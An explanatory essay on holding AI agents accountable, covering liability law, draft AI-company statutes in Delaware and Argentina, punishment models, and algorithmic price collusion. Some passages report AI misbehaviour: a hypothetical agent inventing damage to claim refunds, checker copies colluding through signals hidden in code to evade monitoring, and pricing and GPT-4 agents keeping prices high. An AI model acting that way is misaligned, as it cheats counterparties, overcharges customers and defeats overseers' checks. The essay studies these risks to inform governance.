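Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make agents legally accountable. One is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or firm responsible for all its actions. This gives the victim somebody to sue and gives whoever profits from the agent a reason to control it.

But the law seldom holds people responsible for harm they could not foresee or avoid. Hadfield and Koh note that even strict product liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay without being at fault, has exceptions for some unforeseeable events. Similarly, under the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, a principal is generally responsible only for what the agent had, or appeared to have, authority to do. Suppose the shop's owner told the agent to "cut our losses on deliveries", and it invented damage to get refunds. The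 supplier would say the agent appeared to have authority to claim refunds. The owner would answer that he never asked for fraud and could not have predicted it.

A legislature could close this gap by making the owner liable in every case, even for harm that no precaution could have prevented. That seems harsh, but without such a rule the loss would stay with a supplier who had even less control over the agent and no share in its profits. A stronger objection is that owners may not know how to control an agent at all, especially as their instructions become more general. Hadfield and Koh therefore expect that new liability rules may be needed and will affect how developers build agents.

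*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares artificial agents with the human agents that this body of law has dealt with for centuries. Like an artificial agent, a human agent knows things the principal doesn't, has some discretion, and may be disloyal. The conventional remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. A shop can pay a human buyer a bonus, check his expenses, and dismiss or sue him if he steals. Kolt argues that such remedies might not work for artificial agents, because these agents make decisions that people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

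A bonus or a fine works only on an agent designed to respond to it. In the shop, a manager who can read 100 refund claims a day cannot check an agent that makes 10,000, and the agent's stated reasons for a claim may not be what produced it. These problems also weaken the case for principal liability, since an owner who cannot monitor an agent has fewer ways to take precautions. Kolt still includes liability among the principles for governing agents, along with inclusivity and visibility, and argues that these principles need new technical and legal infrastructure.

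### An agent with assets of its own

The other way Hadfield and Koh describe is to make the agent a legal person, as the law did with corporations. The agent could then sue and be sued in its own name. They point out that this would work only if the agent had assets in its own name and under its control, which a court could seize to pay damages.

A supplier could then sue the agent without finding out who owns it or what the owner authorised. Hadfield and colleagues add that businesses may refuse to deal with an agent they cannot sue for breach of contract. They describe legal personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and duties, so an agent could have the right to hold money and the duty to pay taxes without the other rights of a human being. They also mention a separate argument for personhood, based on the agents' wellbeing.

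But they are not convinced that accountability requires it, because existing law on liability, property and corporations can already hold the people behind an agent responsible. They also warn that people could use agents to escape liability. Suppose an owner expects to make $50,000 from a trading agent that has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. If he is responsible for the damage and can pay for it, he expects to lose $100,000 and doesn't run the agent. If the agent is a separate legal person with $20,000 of its own, the victim can sue it, but the owner expects to lose only $2,000 and runs it.

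Making an agent a legal person doesn't ensure that it cares about its assets. If it doesn't, seizing them compensates the victim but doesn't deter the agent, and any deterrence has to come from the owner's fear of losing the investment. The amount of money that can be seized therefore matters more than whether the law calls the agent a person.

### The bills in Delaware and Argentina

Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, has a draft law that would try out a version of this idea. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and let selected applicants test one in a 30-month programme. The draft dated 2 June has no sponsor or bill number. Jenkins (2026) wrote in July that legislators were likely to introduce the bill the following year.

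Applicants would have to prove that they and the AIC have adequate capital, and swear that they can shut down the agent if officials suspend the test. They would also accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, open their records to audit and report harmful incidents. The draft gives them no immunity from civil damages and requires them to obey the state's criminal and consumer protection laws.

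The AIC would still protect its owner. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez explain that the owner would be responsible for the AIC's debts only if the owner failed to fund the company adequately or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. Both have a stake in the proposal. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits applicants, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the state's private partners. They argue that without a legal home, autonomous businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A supporter quoted by Spotlight Delaware says a company would join because of the liability shield.

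The draft requires the AIC's owner to be a Delaware entity, a term that excludes individuals. A victim who gets past the AIC's limited liability may therefore reach another company, whose shareholders have limited liability too. Before admitting an applicant, the committee must decide whether the applicant's plan protects "counterparties" if the test fails. The draft defines a counterparty as an entity too, so this check may not cover an ordinary shopper, although applicants must describe the risks to the public.

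Argentina has gone further in the legislative process. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to reform company law. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* explains that companies could do business through AI agents, without employees, if they included the word "Automated" in their names. The bill would also create a kind of company that runs on a blockchain, a shared digital record, and makes decisions through software.

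The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the blockchain company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The promoter's liability ends once the company is properly registered. If the company's software later causes harm, the victim has a claim against the company's assets, and against a human administrator who acted with intent, abused his powers or broke the law. The victim of an accident may therefore have only the company's assets to rely on.

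The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human would create the kind of liability gap that corporate law exists to prevent. Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate by giving officials a named entity to deal with. Both points can be true, since officials may know which company to sue but find that it has no money. Diario Judicial (2026), an Argentine legal newspaper, calls how to attribute will, responsibility and evidence the most delicate legal question when a business has no human operators.

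Congress was still considering the government's bill in late August 2026, according to Hadfield and colleagues. Other Argentine proposals put more emphasis on human responsibility. One company-law bill published by the Argentine Chamber of Deputies also provides for new technological structures, but requires identifiable humans to remain responsible. Another, the *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, would establish civil liability for harm caused by AI systems. Its stated aim is to ensure that victims receive compensation.

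## Who punishes the punishers, and whom the cooperation serves

A marketplace that holds a shop's deposit could keep it when the shop has done nothing wrong, or take a bribe to let a cheat off. Villagers might not bother to punish anyone. Even when everyone enforces the rules faithfully, the rules may serve a group's members at the expense of outsiders.

### Punishing people who let offenders off

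In 1986 Robert Axelrod, who had organised the tournaments that tit-for-tat won, proposed that groups need a metanorm, a norm of punishing anyone who ignores an offence. He simulated 20 agents. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each of them sees the defection with probability *S*, which changes from one opportunity to the next, and an agent that sees it can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Under the metanorm, agents can also punish anyone they see ignoring a defection, on the same terms. Every four rounds, the most successful agents produce the most copies of themselves.

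Without the metanorm of punishing those who fail to punish defectors, agents that never punish get higher payoffs and spread, and then defection spreads too. With the metanorm, cooperation took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, each lasting 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) repeated the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Cooperation was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

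A rough calculation shows why. If everybody punishes whenever they can, a defector expects to lose 19 × 9 × *S*, or 171*S*. Defecting gains 3, so it is worthwhile only if *S* is below 3/171, about 1.8%. An agent that sees a defection and ignores it avoids the loss of 2 from punishing, but each of the 18 remaining agents may notice and punish it, for an expected loss of 18 × 9 × *S*, or 162*S*. So ignoring the defection is worthwhile if *S* is below 2/162, about 1.2%. When agents are well behaved, they defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, and then anyone who ignores the defection is unlikely to be seen either. As a result, agents gradually stop punishing and defection returns.

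Galan and Izquierdo found that a stronger temptation to defect could protect the norm. When defecting gained an agent 10 instead of 3, agents defected more openly, those who ignored the defections got caught, and cooperation lasted in almost all runs. When they cut both the penalty for ignoring a defection and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, cooperation quickly collapsed. They think the milder version is more realistic, since people grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who don't grumble.

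*The evolution of metanorms* (2009) also repeats the simulation and broadly supports Axelrod's findings. But metanorms failed there when groups had unequal power, unless agents had further ways to punish. Axelrod assumed that agents were equally inclined to punish defectors and to punish those who let defection go unpunished. In the other replication, Galan and Izquierdo doubt that cooperation could last without this link, because agents could obey the norm and leave its enforcement to others, but the 2009 replication did not find the link necessary.

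Metanorms also raise the question of who punishes people who ignore a breach of the metanorm. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the problem as cooperators exploiting punishers. It shrinks as behaviour improves. Suppose punishing a thief costs a villager 1. In a village with thirty thieves, someone who punishes them all ends up 30 poorer than an honest neighbour who never punishes. With one thief, the difference is only 1. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) uses a similar asymmetry to explain how such punishment could evolve in large groups. This explains more easily how a village stays honest than how it gets from thirty thieves to one.

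### Paying for punishment in advance

Also in 1986, Toshio Yamagishi reported an experiment in which people could jointly pay for punishment. Members of four-person groups contributed to a common good and then to a separate fund, which paid for a fine on whoever had contributed least. He argued that people who see that goodwill alone will fail may still be willing to pay for a system that makes others cooperate.

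Suppose Fehr and Gächter's four players had such a fund, and each token in it took two from the lowest contributor. Free-riding gains a player 12 tokens, so the fund needs at least 6 to deter it, or 1.5 from each player. A player whose 1.5 tokens complete the fund has a selfish reason to pay, because the threat keeps her earnings from the project at 32 tokens instead of 20. But if the others have already put in 6, she can keep her money, and if they have put in nothing, her 1.5 tokens are too few to deter anyone. The fund reduces the temptation to free-ride from 12 tokens to 1.5 but doesn't remove it.

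*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) uses a model, first published in 2010, to compare peer punishment with a pool that members pay into before they know whether anyone will free-ride. Paying in advance looks wasteful, because a village with a constable must pay his wage even in a year without thefts, whereas neighbours who punish thieves themselves would spend nothing that year.

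The advantage of the pool is that everyone can see who has paid. With peer punishment, nobody can tell in a year without thefts which villagers would punish a thief, so those who wouldn't can become common unnoticed. With a pool, the constable can check his list and fine anyone who has not paid. In the model, where players copy those who earn more, the pool prevails if it punishes non-payers as well as free-riders, and otherwise peer punishment does. A later experiment, in which 18 groups of 12 to 14 people played 50 rounds, had similar results. Players moved towards the pool when it could punish non-payers. Otherwise peer punishment prevailed, but cooperation was less stable.

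Neither system emerged in the model unless players could opt out of the joint project. When free-riders are common, people who stay out earn more than those who take part, so people leave, the free-riders have no one left to exploit, and cooperators can start again. Farmers who all depend on one river cannot opt out. The model also assumes that the constable does his job.

### An enforcer with something to lose

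When a community has an enforcer to punish offenders, its members can also punish them by withdrawing their own cooperation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compared the two methods in a model published in 2020. In the model, producers do work that benefits everyone, including an enforcer, who can punish a producer who shirks, at some loss to himself. If he doesn't, all the producers permanently stop working, so he punishes shirkers to keep the benefits he gets from everyone's work.

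Suppose this work is worth 10 a week to the enforcer, and he values each week's benefits at 0.9 times the previous week's. Future cooperation is then worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 to him, so he will spend up to 90 on punishing a shirker. If every unit he spends takes 2 from the shirker, the shirker can lose up to 180.

Suppose the producers also stop working for a week after each offence. This takes 9, in today's terms, from both the shirker and the enforcer. The enforcer will now spend only 81 on punishment, which takes 162 from the shirker. The shirker's total loss falls from 180 to 171, so adding the community's punishment makes the penalty lighter. If each unit the enforcer spends takes only half a unit from the shirker, the same week without work raises the total from 45 to 49.5.

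This gives the model's main condition. Let *y* be what the enforcer spends and *g*(*y*) what the offender loses. Punishment by the enforcer alone supports the most cooperation if

*g*′(*y*) ≥ 1 at every *y*,

so that each extra unit the enforcer spends hurts the offender by at least one unit. If he is less effective than this, the community may do better to add its own punishment. Where it can exclude the shirker without stopping work for everybody else, it should combine the enforcer's punishment with ostracism. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore expect societies with better means of enforcement to rely more on specialists.

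A specialized enforcer also makes accidents less dangerous. When producers rely on contagion alone, one mistake can start a general collapse. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if a producer slips and the enforcer fails to respond. If each fails independently 1% of the time, both fail together in one of every 10,000 interactions on average.

But the producers must notice when the enforcer fails to punish, and be ready to stop work over it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also leave out enforcers who use their power to rob producers. They consider this problem similar to choosing the right punishment, but that seems to overlook how much an enforcer could gain by robbery. In the example, the enforcer will sacrifice up to 90 to preserve cooperation, which is enough to overcome laziness. If he could seize 500 from the producers and leave, the loss of 90 would not stop him.

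### Guards who watch each other

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. The economist Leonid Hurwicz answered in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), that the chain can close into a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3.

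Hurwicz says the circle of guards works if watching someone is enough to keep them honest, which is a large assumption. Suppose three guards agree to split a treasure worth 300. Each gets 100 by keeping quiet, so someone would have to offer an informer more than 100. If the guards expect to work together for years, they can also punish an informer later, so repeated dealings help thieves trust each other just as they help honest traders.

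Hurwicz's other answers bring in people from outside the circle. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt officials, which gives the supervisor a reason to control them. He also thinks some people refuse to be corrupt and that well-run societies try to make them judges, but he doesn't rely on such people. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed part of it to their own superiors. Higher judicial officials set up a sting, and the corrupt members faced arrest and prosecution. The sting advanced the judicial officials' careers and protected them from blame.

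The officials had more to gain by exposing the scheme than by joining it, and the same can be true of voters, but neither is guaranteed. Voters can react only to what they find out, and a majority may tolerate an official who robs a minority. Each guard also acts on what he expects the next one to do, like the traffic officer in Basu's account of law.

### When the guards are software

If a marketplace uses artificial agents to check other agents' refund claims, Hurwicz's circle costs little to set up but fails more easily. Suppose each checker misses 10% of false claims. Three checkers that make unrelated mistakes will all miss a given false claim only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of one model may all miss the same 10%, because wording that fools one of them fools the others. Adding more copies then does little to raise *p*, the chance that a cheat pays the penalty.

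Copies might also cover for each other. Someone bribing three human guards has to persuade each one separately, but whatever leads one copy to overlook a false claim will probably lead the others to overlook it too. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 check code that another copy might have sabotaged, and warned that the copies could collude, for example through a signal hidden in the code. Using another developer's model as the checker would reduce this risk, although models trained on similar text may share some blind spots.

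A checker's motives are a further problem. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the enforcer punishes shirkers because he would suffer if cooperation collapsed. A language model that checks refunds has no such stake unless somebody designs it to have one, and its owner may gain if it overlooks certain claims.

But people can test software far more thoroughly than they can test a human guard. The marketplace could run a similar sting by planting false claims among the real ones. A checker that lets through one false claim in twenty has a 99.4% chance of missing at least one of 100 planted claims. The test works only if the checker cannot distinguish the planted claims from the real ones. Somebody outside the system must also write the planted claims, look at the results and be willing to replace a checker that fails.

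### Punishment can enforce almost anything

A group with honest guards can still have a bad rule. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) argues that punishment can sustain other behaviors as well as cooperation. Suppose a village of twenty households requires each to burn 10 worth of its harvest every year, and the others punish any household that refuses.

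1. Each of the 19 other households pays 0.5 to take 1 from a household that refuses. Refusing therefore loses a household 19 and burning loses it 10, so it burns.
2. The village treats a household that fails to punish in the same way as one that refuses to burn. Paying 0.5 is much better than losing up to 19, so everyone punishes.
3. Since everyone obeys, the villagers rarely have to punish anybody. Keeping up the threat takes almost nothing from them.
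4. Each household would be 10 better off if the rule disappeared, but no household gains by being the first to ignore it.

These steps work the same way whatever the rule requires, so the same punishment would make the villagers repair a flood wall or persecute a neighbour. This differs from the antisocial punishment seen in some experiments because the villagers need no grudge against anyone. Each of them may privately dislike the rule and enforce it only to avoid being punished.

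Competition between groups might remove some of these rules. A village that burns its grain will be poorer than its neighbours, and its people may leave or copy them. But competition does not protect against a rule that makes members richer by harming outsiders. A village that blocks the river and takes all the water may do better than the villages downstream.

### Merchant guilds

Historians disagree about whether merchant guilds, the associations of traders in medieval and early modern Europe, followed rules of this kind. In 1994 Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued that the guilds protected merchants from rulers. Suppose a ruler collects 10 a year from each of 100 foreign merchants and could seize goods worth 200 from one of them. If next year's money is worth 0.9 of this year's, that merchant's future payments are worth 90, so the ruler gains by robbing the merchant. If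 all 100 merchants stay away in response, the ruler loses 9,000.

It is hard to keep every merchant away during a boycott, because foreign goods become scarce and expensive and a merchant who breaks the boycott can make a large profit. A guild makes the boycott hold by punishing members who trade. The ruler's promise to protect merchants then becomes believable, so more of them come and he collects more in taxes. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast cite the German Hansa, a league of trading towns that began an embargo against Flanders in 1358 and won better terms two years later.

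Sheilagh Ogilvie's 2011 history of European merchant guilds describes them mainly as cartels. Guilds limited who could join, often excluding women, Jews and foreigners. They tried to fix prices and gave rulers money and political support in return for monopolies. Their attacks on rivals could make trade less safe. In her view, guilds lasted for centuries because members and rulers shared the profits, even though customers and excluded traders lost out.

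Both accounts involve the same threat. A guild that can threaten a ruler with the loss of 9,000 for robbing a member can make the same threat if he lets an outsider trade. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast can answer that exclusive rights also helped to sustain the boycott, because members who broke it could lose those rights. That may explain why a guild needed some privileges. But a guild that existed only for protection could have admitted any merchant willing to obey its embargoes, and would have been less necessary once states made trade safe. The long record of exclusion therefore supports Ogilvie on how the guilds treated outsiders, even if some embargoes protected merchants from theft.

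### Pricing software that punishes price cuts

Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple reinforcement-learning programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude and with no way to communicate.

In their basic simulation, two programs repeatedly set prices for similar products that each took 1 to make. Under ordinary competition each would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 a round. If they acted as a single monopolist, each would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337. The researchers measured collusion as

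(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The two programs averaged 85%, so each earned about 0.32 a round. With three programs the average was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own in response, and over the next several rounds both returned to their earlier prices. The temporary price war usually made the first cut unprofitable. Nobody had programmed this punishment, which is milder than grim trigger because it ends. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, in a market where nothing else changed.

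Hadfield and Koh cite later work suggesting that learning programs may instead settle on high prices because they have not tried enough alternatives. The price wars are evidence that punishment plays some part in Calvano's results, but other programs may keep prices high without it. This matters to regulators because a ban on retaliation would not affect programs that had never learned to undercut each other.

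Evidence from real markets is consistent with the simulations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins did not rise if only one appeared to have adopted the software. If both had, margins rose by 28%, according to the first version of the study in 2020. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices.

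Language models do not need long training to set high prices. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a market much like Calvano's. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although their instructions mentioned only their own profit. Small changes in wording affected the results, and prices were lower when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The agents' written plans suggest that those charging more were trying to avoid starting a price war.

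Hadfield and Koh add that a supplier could cause this collusion by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high. Two rival shops might then independently buy the same agent, because each shop earns more when the other has it too.

These results also change how to read some experiments on cooperation. In Tewolde and colleagues' game with two sellers, a perfect score means both kept their prices high, so in a real market their customers would pay more. Agents can also join forces against an outsider more directly, as they did in a July 2026 test.

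### Rules that curb collusion

Competition law in the United States and Europe mainly targets agreements between sellers, and Calvano's programs never made one. A marketplace could intervene without having to prove an agreement. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest found in 2023 that a marketplace could lower the prices set by learning programs by giving more prominent placement to sellers that cut their prices. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may not want lower prices.

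In 2026, Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested rules against collusion among language models in a simulated market where sellers choose how much to supply. They ran each of three arrangements 90 times. The first had no rule against collusion, and the second added a written ban to the agents' prompts. In the third, a public document set out what counted as evidence of collusion, the penalties, and how an offender could return to good standing. Separate software looked for the evidence and applied the penalties.

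Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule and 5.6% of runs with an enforced rule. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement. This supports the view that artificial agents respond to sanctions that software carries out, and that stating a rule in a prompt may not be enough. But the researchers ran the enforcement software and had no share in the sellers' profits. If the sellers' trade association ran it, the same software could find and penalise any seller that cut its prices.
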